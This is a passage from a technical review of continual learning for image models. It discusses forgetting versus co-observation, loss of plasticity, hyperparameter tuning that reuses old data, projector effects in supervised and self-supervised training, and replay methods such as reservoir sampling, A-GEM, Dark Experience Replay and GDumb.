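Hess, Jha and colleagues attribute the step between naive training and the ensemble to forgetting. They attribute the next step, from 2.2 to 3.9 points, to co-observation, the benefit of training on the data together. The two steps are almost the same size on supervised ImageNet-100. The second step also appeared with 8 or 12 chunks.

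A small experiment with digits shows how separate training can miss a useful feature. The first task was to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, and the second was to tell digits below 5 from the rest in noisy images. The final test was to tell odd from even in noisy images. Training on the tasks separately does not push an encoder to learn features that distinguish odd from even despite noise, because neither task requires them. Both forms of joint training beat the ensemble on this test.

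Random chunks don't differ in this way, but each is a smaller sample. A shortcut that happens to work on one chunk can fail on another, and training on both at once penalises it. With identically distributed chunks, the co-observation effect is therefore hard to distinguish from the advantage of a larger training set. It still matters just as much to someone who has to train on one chunk at a time.

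The researchers checked two other explanations. First, the ensemble has four times as many features as a single model, so they compressed its features to the single model's number. This changed final accuracy by no more than a point, and the ensemble still scored below incremental joint training every time. Second, the saved copies come from a learner that was forgetting during training, which could have made later chunks harder to learn. They therefore built the ensemble from models trained with distillation, which gave little or no improvement.

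Replay and distillation fall between these reference points on ImageNet-100:

| Method | Supervised | Barlow Twins | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, 1,250 images per earlier chunk (about 3%) | 79.4 | 69.7 | 54.8 |
| Replay, 6,250 images per earlier chunk (about 15%) | 80.6 | 71.6 | 56.6 |
| Replay, 12,500 images per earlier chunk (about 30%) | 81.3 | 72.6 | 60.2 |
| Distillation | 79.9 | 72.1 | not tested |

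The paper's percentages match the final buffer as a share of the whole training set. As shares of each earlier chunk, the buffers are about 4%, 20% and 40%. The middle buffer matched the ensemble with supervised training and Barlow Twins, but scored 3 points below it with I-JEPA.

Hess, Jha and colleagues say the largest buffer closed half the gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training, but by their own figures it closed about a third with supervised training, 60% with Barlow Twins and 14% with I-JEPA. Their explanation is that replay both prevents forgetting and lets the model train on old and new images together, while distillation only preserves what the old model knew. The results mostly fit this, although distillation with Barlow Twins scored 0.8 points above the ensemble, so the ensemble isn't a strict upper limit for methods that see one chunk at a time.

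The study used the same training schedules for every approach instead of tuning them for each one. It doesn't establish how large the effect is in models with billions of weights. It also doesn't claim that co-observation usually matters as much as forgetting, which is often much worse when the tasks differ.

### Loss of plasticity

A network that has trained for a long time can become worse at learning anything new, even if it remembers its old tasks. Hess, Jha and colleagues credit Dohare and colleagues (2024) and others with establishing this loss of plasticity as a problem separate from forgetting. In the accuracy matrix, forgetting appears as falling accuracy down a column. Loss of plasticity lowers the diagonal entries, but so does a harder task, so each entry should be compared with the accuracy of a new network trained on the same task. Intransigence is a broader measure, because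 a penalty or a lack of old data can also make a new task harder to learn.

Incremental joint training uses all the earlier data, so ordinary forgetting can't explain why it does worse than joint training from scratch. Hess, Jha and colleagues attribute this gap to loss of plasticity. The gap was less than a point with supervised training, 2.9 points with Barlow Twins and 6.7 with I-JEPA, where it was larger than the gap due to forgetting.

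The two forms of joint training also spread their steps differently. On CIFAR-100, joint training from scratch passed over every image 100 times, but incremental joint training passed over the images in the last chunk only about 25 times. Part of the gap may therefore come from less training on the newest data. Training a new network on the last stage's schedule would help separate the two causes.

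### Tuning as a hidden revisit

A method can follow the access rule during training and still break it when someone chooses its hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or penalty strength. In the two-weight model, suppose the only setting is the number of gradient steps on task B. After n steps, the loss on A is (1 − 0.5ⁿ)² and the loss on B is 0.25ⁿ. Their sum is smallest after one step, when each is 0.25. Someone who can see only B's loss would keep training. Choosing to stop after one step requires A's example to compute the loss on A, even if no gradient uses that example.

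Continual learning researchers commonly train on the whole task sequence with each candidate setting and keep the setting that does best on validation data from all the tasks. *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) argues that this violates the principle of visiting each task once, in order, but still tunes competing methods this way to give them the best possible chance. The practice continues in *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning* (2026), which chooses settings separately for every method and division of a dataset, using 20% of the data from each class.

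Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tested whether results obtained this way carry over to new data. They chose each method's settings on one dataset, then applied them to a sequence from another dataset with the same number of tasks and classes. For each method, they tried 30 random combinations of settings on five class orders. In more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading class-incremental methods failed to reproduce their reported advantage. On 100 new ImageNet classes, two recent methods, FOSTER and MEMO, did much worse than older methods they had beaten on the tuning data.

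Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of choosing settings:

| Data used for tuning | Compatible with a ban on revisiting? |
|---|---|
| Validation data from the whole sequence | No |
| First task only | Yes |
| Current task only | Yes |
| Current task and the buffer | Only if the rule allows the buffer |
| Current task and old validation sets | Only if the rule allows keeping those sets |

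No procedure consistently gave better accuracy than the others, so the usual violation brought no reliable benefit. Tuning on the first task also required much less training. With 20 settings and ten tasks, it takes about 30 single-task training runs, compared with about 200 for the other procedures. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) tunes on the first task in its experiments.

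Tuning on the first task can find a good learning rate, but it can't show how strongly to protect old knowledge, because there is nothing yet to forget. Lee and colleagues tested only replay methods, so their result may not apply to methods that depend on the strength of a penalty. For those methods, *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (2026) first finds the best accuracy the model can reach on the current task without protection, then uses it as a reference for choosing the penalty from current data alone. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier procedure that starts with the strongest protection and relaxes it until the new task reaches a chosen accuracy. Neither procedure can confirm that the model still performs well on the old tasks.

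Tuning a method only for the new task can make it look worse than it is. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned a language model to use software tools and compared two settings of the same method. One setting scored 1.03 points lower than the other on the new task but 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities. Comparing a baseline tuned for the new task with a proposed method tuned for both would therefore favour the proposed method, even if it were no better. Tuning for retention requires validation data on the earlier abilities, which the access rule has to allow.

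A fairer procedure combines Cha and Cho's separate tuning data with the earlier approach in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018), which sets aside some similar tasks for tuning and then makes only one pass through the remaining tasks.

1. Write down which old data the rule allows for training, for tuning and for evaluation.
2. Build a practice sequence from permitted data, such as a public dataset, with about as many tasks and classes as the real sequence and the same information at test time.
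3. Give every method the same number of trial settings and the same criterion, including naive training and simple replay.
4. Fix the settings, or a rule for adjusting them from the current task, before starting the real sequence.
5. Train once for each task order, and don't use the old tasks' test results to change a setting, choose a checkpoint or decide when to stop.
6. Report the full accuracy matrix, with the variation between orders and the results of joint training.

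Without similar data for a practice sequence, researchers can choose the learning rate using the first task and the strength of protection using the current one. The old test sets then provide the first evidence of whether that protection was strong enough. Anyone who changes the settings in response needs new tasks for the next test.

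## Comparing forgetting with and without labels

An encoder trained naively on a sequence of tasks usually forgets less without labels than with them. The lack of labels seems to be only part of the reason. Self-supervised methods also train through a small extra network, the projector, and a supervised network with a projector often outperforms them.

### Results that favour training without labels

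Madaan and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on three split datasets. Split CIFAR-10 has five tasks of two classes each. Split CIFAR-100 and Split Tiny-ImageNet, which has slightly larger photographs, each have 20 tasks of five classes. After each task, the team froze the encoder and tested its features with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The table gives final average accuracy in percent and, in brackets, forgetting in percentage points.

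| Training | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 | Split Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, with labels | 82.9 (14.3) | 61.1 (31.2) | 53.1 (33.2) |
| Naive, SimSiam | 90.1 (5.4) | 75.4 (10.2) | 71.1 (9.5) |
| Naive, Barlow Twins | 87.7 (4.1) | 72.0 (9.5) | 66.3 (8.9) |
| Joint, with labels | 97.8 | 93.9 | 91.8 |
| Joint, SimSiam | 95.8 | 86.3 | 82.9 |
| Joint, Barlow Twins | 95.5 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

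Joint training did better with labels on every dataset, but naive training did better without them. Weak initial learning explains little of SimSiam's low forgetting. On Split CIFAR-100, adding the forgetting back to the final accuracy gives an average best score per task of about 91% with labels and 85% with SimSiam. The supervised encoder learned the tasks somewhat better but forgot so much that it finished 14 points behind SimSiam.

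With a small buffer, supervised training overtook naive SimSiam on two of the datasets. Dark Experience Replay, which stores old images and the model's old outputs, reached 79.5% on Split CIFAR-100 with labels and 200 stored images, 4 points above naive SimSiam. SimSiam reached 80.1% without a buffer when Madaan and colleagues penalised changes to important weights, and 82.3% with LUMP, their own replay method.

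They also reduced the training set from 2,500 images per task to 100. Accuracy fell by 15.8 points on average without labels and by 32.2 points with labels. They conjecture that a model trained with a self-supervised loss has to distinguish all the images from one another, so it learns more than the differences between classes.

Besides the use of labels, the two kinds of training differed in length, batch size and how the images were cropped. The supervised models made 50 passes over each task, while the self-supervised ones made 200 and used larger batches. More passes made the supervised models worse, so the shorter schedule did not put them at a disadvantage. However, Madaan and colleagues took the supervised settings from an earlier paper but tuned those for the self-supervised continual learning methods.

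Davari and colleagues found a similar pattern with SimCLR, a self-supervised method with a contrastive loss. They followed a linear probe's accuracy on the first of ten CIFAR-100 tasks. SimCLR's accuracy started below that of the supervised networks and dropped when training on the second task began, but then stayed almost flat. With ordinary supervised training, accuracy kept falling for several tasks. SimCLR's accuracy also stayed flat over a sequence of 200 tasks made from small ImageNet images.

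In the same experiments, a supervised contrastive loss did at least as well, although it uses labels. Its probe accuracy dropped once and then slowly rose. This is evidence against the idea that labels themselves cause the forgetting.

The advantage also appeared at a larger scale. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2021) split the full ImageNet into four chunks and trained mainly with MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, in *How Well Does Self-Supervised Pre-Training Perform with Streaming Data?* They tested the features on 12 other datasets, which measures how useful the features are for new tasks more than how well the model retains old ones. When each chunk held a random sample of images or of classes, sequential self-supervised training did about as well as joint training. It fell clearly behind when the chunks differed greatly in subject. In every case, training sequentially hurt supervised learning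 more than self-supervised learning.

Training in sequence still has some drawbacks under self-supervision. In Hess and colleagues' ImageNet-100 experiments, the co-observation gap was also pronounced without labels.

### Adding a projector to supervised training

SimSiam and Barlow Twins pass the encoder's features through a projector, a small network of one or more layers, before applying the loss, and discard the projector after training. An ordinary supervised network has only a linear head on top of the encoder, so comparing it with either method changes both the architecture and whether labels are used.

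In *Revisiting Supervision for Continual Representation Learning*, Marczak, Cygert and colleagues (2023) separated these factors by adding a projector between the supervised encoder and its head. They trained a ResNet-18 naively, without a buffer, and tested the frozen encoder with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-100, 5 tasks |
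|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 59.8 | 45.3 | 23.1 | 40.4 |
| Supervised with projector | 65.9 | 61.9 | 47.1 | 62.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 76.2 | 54.1 | 40.0 | 57.0 |
| SimCLR | 72.4 | 48.9 | 33.4 | 54.7 |

The projector raised supervised accuracy on all four sequences, and on three of them it put the supervised network ahead of both self-supervised methods. Marczak and colleagues tuned every method's learning rate on the five-task CIFAR-100 sequence, so the scores on that sequence may be slightly high, but the methods ranked in the same order on the 20-task sequence and on ImageNet-100.

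On CIFAR-10, Barlow Twins stayed more than 10 points ahead. Each CIFAR-10 task has only two classes, so the labels train the network to make only one distinction at a time. That may be why labels help less there, although results from one dataset aren't enough to establish this.

On five-task CIFAR-100, a purely linear projector gave 46.7%, barely more than using no projector. A single block with a linear layer, batch normalisation and a nonlinearity gave about 61%, and extra blocks added almost nothing. Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its mean and spread within the batch, contributed the most; without it, the same block gave 53.9%.

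This approach works even when some labels are missing or wrong. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks of 20 classes each, the supervised network with a projector outperformed Barlow Twins while training on about 30% of the images in each task, whereas Barlow Twins trained on all of them. It also outperformed Barlow Twins when 40% of its labels were wrong.

### Low forgetting without much retention

Marczak and colleagues also trained networks on one whole dataset and then another. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, including for networks never trained on it. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

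| Training data | Supervised | Barlow Twins | Supervised with projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 88.8 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | 81.3 | 79.1 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 only | 79.4 | 80.8 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10, then SVHN | 29.6 | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| SVHN only | 27.3 | 58.6 | 56.3 |

Barlow Twins forgot less than ordinary supervised training after CIFAR-100 (9.7 points against 12.4), but its final accuracy was lower. It would also have done slightly better on CIFAR-10 if it had been trained only on CIFAR-100. Its features were useful for CIFAR-10 mostly because they were general ones learned from CIFAR-100, not because it had retained what it learned first. Only the supervised network with a projector still clearly benefited from the earlier training, by 4.3 points after CIFAR-100 and 6.4 after SVHN.

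The negative result for Barlow Twins depends on the training schedule. When Marczak and colleagues trained it for 100 passes at a lower learning rate, as they had the supervised network, the earlier training helped. But that schedule gave worse final accuracy on a long sequence.

The projector has a disadvantage when the learner can't return to old data. Marczak and colleagues stored the average feature vector of each CIFAR-10 class, trained on CIFAR-100, and then classified CIFAR-10 images by the nearest stored average. Accuracy was 55.3% with ordinary supervised training, 48.0% with Barlow Twins and 36.7% with supervised training with a projector. When they recomputed the averages from old data, the projector network did best, at about 75%. Its features still separated the classes very well but had moved further from their old positions.

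### Choosing among five classes or a hundred

Both Madaan and colleagues and Marczak and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks and trained ResNet-18, but they reported very different results. Ordinary supervised training scored 61.1% in one paper and 23.1% in the other, and Barlow Twins scored 72.0% and 40.0%, respectively.

The classifiers differ in much the same way as task-incremental and class-incremental tests. Madaan and colleagues compare a test image only with training images from its own task, so there are five possible classes and random guessing gives 20% accuracy. Marczak and colleagues use the whole dataset, which has 100 classes, so guessing gives 1%.

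The training schedules, image augmentations and tuning also differ, so there is no simple way to convert one paper's percentages into the other's. Comparisons within each paper are safer. In both, Barlow Twins beats ordinary supervised training by more than 10 points on this sequence, so its advantage doesn't depend on giving the classifier the task identity. Davari and colleagues' probe on the first task distinguishes between that task's ten classes, so it is closer to the test Madaan and colleagues used.

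### Why self-supervised features may be more robust

Researchers have proposed several causes for the difference. Experiments that changed the network and then measured forgetting support two of them, the projector and the compression of deep layers, although the experiments on deep layers gave conflicting results. The evidence for the other causes is correlational.

**Collapse within classes.** Cross-entropy does little to preserve differences between images of the same class. Late in training, the features of each class tend to gather around a single point, which is called neural collapse. The features of a network trained on ships and trucks could then encode little more than which of the two an image shows. If later training damages that distinction, few other features could separate the two classes. Self-supervised methods need features that vary between images, and Barlow Twins also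 penalises features that duplicate one another.

Marczak and colleagues counted how many independent directions account for 95% of the variation in the features. With ordinary supervised training, the number was close to the number of classes in the training set. It was higher with Barlow Twins, and adding the projector to the supervised network moved its number closer to that of Barlow Twins. This fits the explanation, but the projector may have reduced forgetting in some other way and increased the number of directions as a side effect.

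Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining*, had already tested the projector outside continual learning. They trained on 652 ImageNet classes, mostly living things, and tested the frozen features on 348 classes of man-made objects. Adding a projector to supervised training raised accuracy from 55.9% to 63.1%. Removing it from BYOL, a self-supervised method, lowered accuracy from 62.3% to 39.0%. The projector also increased variation within classes and roughly halved the average correlation between features in the supervised network. These experiments show that the projector improves transfer to new classes, but they don't measure forgetting.

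**Compression in deep layers.** Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found in *The Tunnel Effect* that deep supervised networks often learn most of their useful features in the earlier layers. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, compress these features until they vary in only about as many directions as there are classes. They trained VGG-19, a 19-layer network, on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Accuracy on the first task fell from 92% to 51%. A new classifier trained on the features from before the tunnel reached 74.4% on that task, but one trained on the tunnel's output reached only 56.1%. Shorter networks learned the tasks about as well and forgot much less.

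*What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) reports the opposite result for ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, split into two tasks of 50 classes. After the second task, retraining the early layers together with the first task's tunnel recovered 51.4% on the first task, while retraining the early layers alone recovered 45.6%. The tunnel helped with high-resolution images too. The paper also found that tunnels are usually strongest with few classes and small images, so results from CIFAR-10 may exaggerate their importance.

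Neither paper compares forgetting in supervised and self-supervised networks under controlled conditions, but the 2024 paper examined eight widely used pre-trained networks. Most had no tunnel, and a supervised and a self-supervised ResNet-50 both had a weak one. It is therefore doubtful that compression in deep layers explains the effect of labels in large networks.

Madaan and colleagues conjecture that self-supervised training produces features that are useful for many tasks, so later training changes them less. They trained encoders on the Split CIFAR-10 tasks in sequence, with no method to prevent forgetting, and then tested them by classifying CIFAR-100 images. Accuracy was 34.5% with SimSiam and 17.4% with labels. When the encoders were trained on all the CIFAR-10 tasks together, accuracy was 39.6% and 27.7%. Most of SimSiam's advantage was therefore present without sequential training,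 and so without forgetting. This supports the claim that its features are more general, but doesn't show that this generality protects them from being forgotten.

By the curvature formula, the same change in the weights causes less forgetting when the old task's loss surface is flatter. Hu and colleagues found flatter minima in self-supervised models and hypothesize that this explains their robustness. Madaan and colleagues plotted the first task's loss around the weights and also saw a flatter surface for models trained without labels, but only at the end of the task sequence. The surfaces with and without labels looked similar right after the first task.

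The timing matters because the formula uses the surface at the end of the old task. A difference that appears only after 20 tasks could be a result of forgetting rather than a cause. Neither paper flattened a surface while holding the rest of training fixed, so the evidence for this cause is weak.

**The projector.** The evidence for the projector is the strongest, because Marczak and colleagues added it without changing the labels or the type of loss. When they removed it from a network with a supervised contrastive loss, accuracy on five-task CIFAR-100 fell from 49.4% to 23.7%, well below ordinary cross-entropy, so a contrastive loss is evidently not enough by itself. It is unclear which of the projector's effects on the features matters most. It may absorb changes that would otherwise reach the encoder. Resetting it before each task improved supervised accuracy slightly, from 60.1% to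 61.9%. Marczak and colleagues suspect this is because the projector holds task-specific knowledge that interferes with new learning.

### Where the evidence stands in 2026

In their July 2026 survey of self-supervised continual learning for images, Masip and colleagues still describe the method's greater robustness as a recurring finding. They attribute it to general features and flatter loss surfaces, and don't discuss the projector as a cause. They cite the 2024 study of tunnels as evidence that tunnels cause significant forgetting, although that study's continual learning experiment suggests the opposite.

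The survey is more cautious about how far the finding extends. Most experiments on images alone use small networks such as ResNet-18 and datasets such as CIFAR, and few researchers have studied large models. Researchers also divide the data differently and use different probes, so it is hard to tell whether a better score comes from the method or the test. Results for one self-supervised loss may not hold for another. In one experiment, BYOL was unstable under naive training while other methods were stable.

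Forgetting also remains a problem without labels. According to Masip and colleagues, several studies found that the performance gap between sequential and joint training widens as the number of tasks grows. They add that small tasks can make self-supervised training unstable, but Madaan and colleagues got good results with 100 images per task. The effect of task size probably depends on the method and the test.

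Self-supervised methods usually also take more compute to train. Marczak and colleagues made 500 passes over each task for the self-supervised methods and 100 for the supervised ones. Shortening the self-supervised schedule lowered accuracy, though the difference shrank over a long sequence of tasks. Lengthening the supervised schedule also lowered accuracy, so giving both the same number of passes would put one of them at a disadvantage. A fair comparison requires tuning each schedule separately and reporting the compute.

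### Choosing a method when labels are available

If every task has labels and several classes, supervised training with a projector is the best starting point. The projector adds little overhead during training and none at test time, because it is removed before then. With only two or three classes per task, a self-supervised method is also worth testing, given the CIFAR-10 result.

The choice between training with and without labels matters less once the learner uses a remedy for forgetting. On five-task ImageNet-100, distillation raised the accuracy of ordinary supervised training from 40.4% to 67.0%, even without a projector. CaSSLe, a distillation method for self-supervised learning, raised Barlow Twins from 57.0% to 64.9%. On five-task CIFAR-10, self-supervised training with distillation still performed better. A team that plans to use distillation or replay should compare the complete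 methods, because the ranking under naive training may not hold.

The rules on access to old data can also affect the choice. All the nearest-neighbour and probe results in this comparison used old labelled data to classify old images. If a deployed system can't refit its classifier, accuracy with stored class averages or the original head is more relevant, and the projector's larger feature drift could outweigh its advantage.

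The intended use of the features matters too. Self-supervised methods such as SimCLR learn to ignore whatever their augmentations change, so an encoder trained to give the same features for an image in different colours may be poor at telling ripe fruit from unripe. But after training on ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins beat the supervised projector network at recognising textures, although the projector network averaged higher across eight new datasets (41.9% against 36.1%).

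When only some examples have labels, a hybrid method can train on all of them. Masip and colleagues describe several designs. The simplest adds a self-supervised loss to the cross-entropy loss. In DualNet, a slow learner builds general features with the Barlow Twins loss, and a fast learner adapts them for classification. Kaizen trains its encoder without labels and updates a classifier whenever a labelled example arrives, using replay and distillation to protect both from forgetting. In MAE-CIL, a masked autoencoder compresses the stored images so the same buffer holds more of them.

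*CLAD-Net* (2025) recognises people's activities from wearable sensors. Its self-supervised part trains on all the data, while its classifier uses only the labelled examples. With labels for only 10% or 20% of the data, it forgot less than elastic weight consolidation, Learning without Forgetting and a form of Dark Experience Replay. Without the self-supervised part, it forgot more in every case.

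Masip and colleagues conclude that self-supervision consistently helps supervised continual learning, but few of these comparisons establish whether it still helps a supervised network that already has a projector. A team considering a hybrid should include that network, trained only on the labelled examples, as a baseline and compare both forgetting and accuracy on new tasks.

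## When earlier examples may be stored or regenerated

If the learner may store examples from earlier tasks, the simplest remedy is experience replay, which trains on them together with the current ones. *Online Continual Learning* (2025), a systematic review, lists it among the most widely used methods for learning from a stream. Generative replay uses examples produced by a generator instead of stored ones.

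### The replay algorithm

Replay adds a buffer to naive training and doubles each batch. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, describe a training step as follows:

1. Draw a batch from the current task (ten examples in their experiments).
2. Draw an equally large batch at random from the buffer.
3. Take one gradient step on both batches together.
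4. Decide which of the current examples enter the buffer.

The total loss is the sum of the losses on the current batch and the replayed batch. *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay* (2023) says that replay is equivalent to joint training if the buffer holds all the earlier data. The starting weights and the share of old examples in each batch may still differ, however.

The usual rule for the last step is reservoir sampling, which keeps a uniform random sample of a stream of unknown length. While the buffer has room, the algorithm stores every example. Once the buffer is full, with M examples, the algorithm draws a random whole number from 1 to n when the nth example arrives. If the number is M or less, the new example replaces the one in that slot. Otherwise, the algorithm discards the new example.

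After n examples, each one is in the buffer with probability M/n. To see why, suppose this holds at n. The next example enters with probability M/(n + 1). It overwrites any particular slot with probability 1/(n + 1), so an older example remains with probability

M/n × n/(n + 1) = M/(n + 1)

A buffer of 1,000 examples holds 10% of the stream after 10,000 examples have arrived and 2% after 50,000. The rule for updating the buffer needs neither labels nor task boundaries.

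In the two-weight model, the buffer holds task A's only example. Training on B with replay minimises (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + w₁², again with a step size of 0.25.

| Step | Weights | Prediction on A (target 2) | Prediction on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.25) | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.375, 1.375) | 1.75 | 0.375 |
| 20 | (0.01, 1.98) | 1.99 | 0.01 |

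The first step is the same as in naive training because the model still predicts A correctly, so the replayed example has zero gradient. Once A's prediction is too low, its gradient update raises both weights, including w₂, which B's example never changes. Training approaches (0, 2), the only pair of weights that solves both tasks.

### How few stored examples are enough

In practice, a buffer usually holds only a small sample of each task. Chaudhry and colleagues tested how small that sample can be on 17 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each. They trained the model in a single pass over the data and gave it the task identity at test time. The table shows final average accuracy in percent for different numbers of stored images per class. A ring buffer reserves the same number of slots for every class and keeps the latest examples of each.

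| Method | 1 image | 3 images | 5 images | 13 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, reservoir sampling | 53.1 | 59.7 | 65.5 | 68.5 |
| Replay, ring buffer | 56.2 | 60.9 | 62.6 | 64.3 |
| A-GEM | 54.9 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 63.1 |

Storing even one image per class worked much better than naive training, which reached 40.6%, or elastic weight consolidation, which reached 41.2%. With 13 stored images per class, replay matched joint training at 68.3%. That is low for joint training, which reached 93.9% on a similar test by Madaan and colleagues after 50 passes over the data.

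Reservoir sampling did worst with one image per class because it doesn't balance the classes. If 85 slots hold a uniform sample from 85 equally common classes, about 37% of the classes will have no example. With three slots per class, the figure falls to about 5%. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest starting with reservoir sampling and switching to a balanced buffer when any class has only one example left.

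In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, a small buffer can also be enough to limit forgetting. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) trained a model on a sequence of tasks with 900 million video frames. A buffer of 5 million frames led to only slightly more forgetting than one of 450 million.

Such small buffers work even though the network can memorise them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had rejected direct training on stored examples because of this memorisation. Chaudhry and colleagues tested the objection with two tasks of rotated digits and ten stored images, one per digit. The network did memorise the images, and its loss on them fell almost to zero. When it trained only on these images, its accuracy on the first task fell from 85% to 40%.

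When the network trained on the second task as well as the ten images, its accuracy on the first task was higher than under naive training, whatever the difference in angle. They attribute this to the new data acting as a regulariser, which limits how closely the network can fit the ten images. This works best when the tasks are related. When one task's digits were almost upside down, so that a 2 could look like a 5, training on both gave only 30% accuracy, worse than training on the ten images alone.

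### How the main variants use the buffer

*iCaRL* (2016) changes which examples the buffer holds and how the model classifies. It chooses examples by herding, which adds them one at a time, each time picking the example that brings the chosen set's average features closest to the class average. For example, if a class has four images with a single feature whose values are 2, 4, 5 and 9, the class average is 5, and herding picks 5, then 4, then 9.

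For each new group of classes, *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (2018) explains, iCaRL copies the current classifier and then trains on the new data and the stored examples with two losses. The classification loss uses the true labels, and the distillation loss uses the copy's outputs. At test time, iCaRL ignores the head. It averages the features φ of the stored examples P_y for each class and picks the class with the nearest average:

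μ_y = (1/|P_y|) Σ φ(p), prediction = argmin_y ‖φ(x) − μ_y‖

The averages come from the current encoder, so they change as the features change. A classification head biased towards recent classes doesn't affect them, but features that no longer separate the classes do.

**GEM and A-GEM** use the stored examples to check each update, not to train on. GEM, the method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, aims to keep the loss on every old task's stored examples from rising above its level before the current task. *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning* (2019) explains that in practice GEM does this by comparing gradients. If the current gradient makes an obtuse angle with an old task's gradient, GEM replaces it with the closest vector that makes no obtuse angle with any old task's gradient. Finding that vector requires solving a small optimisation problem at each step.

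*Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* replaces the separate constraints with one on the average loss over the stored examples. It computes a reference gradient g_ref on a random batch from the buffer. If g · g_ref is negative, the update uses

g − (g · g_ref / g_ref · g_ref) g_ref

which removes the conflicting part. On the benchmark that Prabhu, Torr and Dokania used to compare training times, GEM took 5,238 seconds, A-GEM 449 and naive training 105.

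The two-weight model shows that both methods can keep A from getting worse but don't repair damage already done, as replay does. At (1, 1), A's gradient is zero, so there is no conflict and the first step moves the weights to (0.5, 1), as in naive training. B's gradient is then (1, 0) and A's is (−1, −1), with a dot product of −1. The projected gradient is (0.5, −0.5), which leaves A's prediction unchanged. Training ends at (0, 1.5), where B is correct but A's prediction is still 1.5. A smaller step size would reduce the initial damage but would not repair it. Chaudhry and colleagues saw a similar problem in a real network, where A-GEM failed to fit even the stored examples perfectly.

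Dark Experience Replay stores past inputs along with the model's scores for all classes. These scores contain more information than a label, for example that an image of a 1 looks a little like a 7. Later training penalizes the model in proportion to the squared distance between the stored scores and its current ones. The variant DER++ also stores the true labels and trains on them.

*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* found that reservoir sampling weakened ordinary replay when the buffer was very small, but didn't weaken DER++ in the same way. The paper conjectures that the stored scores preserve some information about classes with no examples left in the buffer. But matching old scores, like distillation, can also preserve a bias towards recent classes.

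### GDumb, a baseline that uses only the buffer

A method with a buffer learns from both the stored examples and the rest of the stream. *GDumb*, by Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, tests how much the stored examples contribute alone. It fills a class-balanced buffer, discards everything else and trains a network from scratch on the buffer when predictions are needed. When a new class arrives and the buffer is full, it removes a random example from the largest class.

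The table compares GDumb with other methods in three class-incremental tests. BiC is Wu and colleagues' method for correcting the bias of the last layer. The CIFAR-10 figures are final accuracies and the CIFAR-100 figures are accuracies averaged over all stages, all in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, one pass, 1,000 stored images | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks, 2,000 stored images | CIFAR-100, 50 classes first, then one at a time |
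|---|---|---|---|
| GDumb | 61.3 | 45.2 | 58.4 |
| Experience replay | 41.3 | – | – |
| GEM | 17.5 | – | – |
| iCaRL | 32.4 | 58.8 | 44.2 |
| BiC | – | 63.8 | 47.1 |

In the CIFAR-10 test, GDumb trained only on the 1,000 images it stored. The other methods stored the same number and trained on all 50,000, yet did worse. Their scores therefore aren't evidence that they retained anything useful from the images they discarded. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) summarises GDumb's claim similarly: methods in these tests need not prevent forgetting of past samples, because training on the latest buffer recovers their full performance.

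The conditions weren't equal, though, because GDumb made many passes over its buffer and used CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another, while its competitors made one pass over the stream. More updates alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since five updates per batch raised replay's accuracy only to 42.4%.

The result reverses with 20 tasks and repeated passes over each. After the last task, iCaRL reached 42.9% accuracy and GDumb 24.1%, so iCaRL had learned a good deal from images it later discarded. GDumb again outperformed iCaRL and BiC when the remaining classes arrived one at a time, as 50 small tasks. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that bias-correction methods need many classes per task and get worse over long sequences.

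GDumb also scored lower than replay (60.3% against 68.5%) on a one-pass CIFAR-100 test with about 13 stored images per class and the task identity given. The network therefore had to distinguish only five classes at a time, and features learned from the whole stream helped more than they did in the one-pass CIFAR-10 test.

*Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) objects that GDumb isn't a valid continual learning strategy, because it trains a model from scratch for every new task instead of adapting the existing one. This retraining makes GDumb impractical when updates are frequent, but doesn't weaken it as a baseline. If a method performs worse than GDumb with the same buffer, there is no evidence that keeping the old weights helped.

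GDumb is also more sensitive than ordinary replay to which examples the buffer contains. *Gradient-matching coresets for continual learning* (2021) selects examples whose combined gradient resembles that of the full data. This improved on reservoir sampling more under GDumb than under ordinary replay. With ordinary replay, a larger buffer may therefore help more than a more elaborate selection rule.

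### Replay without labels

Without labels, the buffer can hold only inputs and, optionally, the features the model previously computed for them. Reservoir sampling still works, but ring buffers with slots for each class, iCaRL's class averages and GDumb's balanced sampler don't, because they require class labels.

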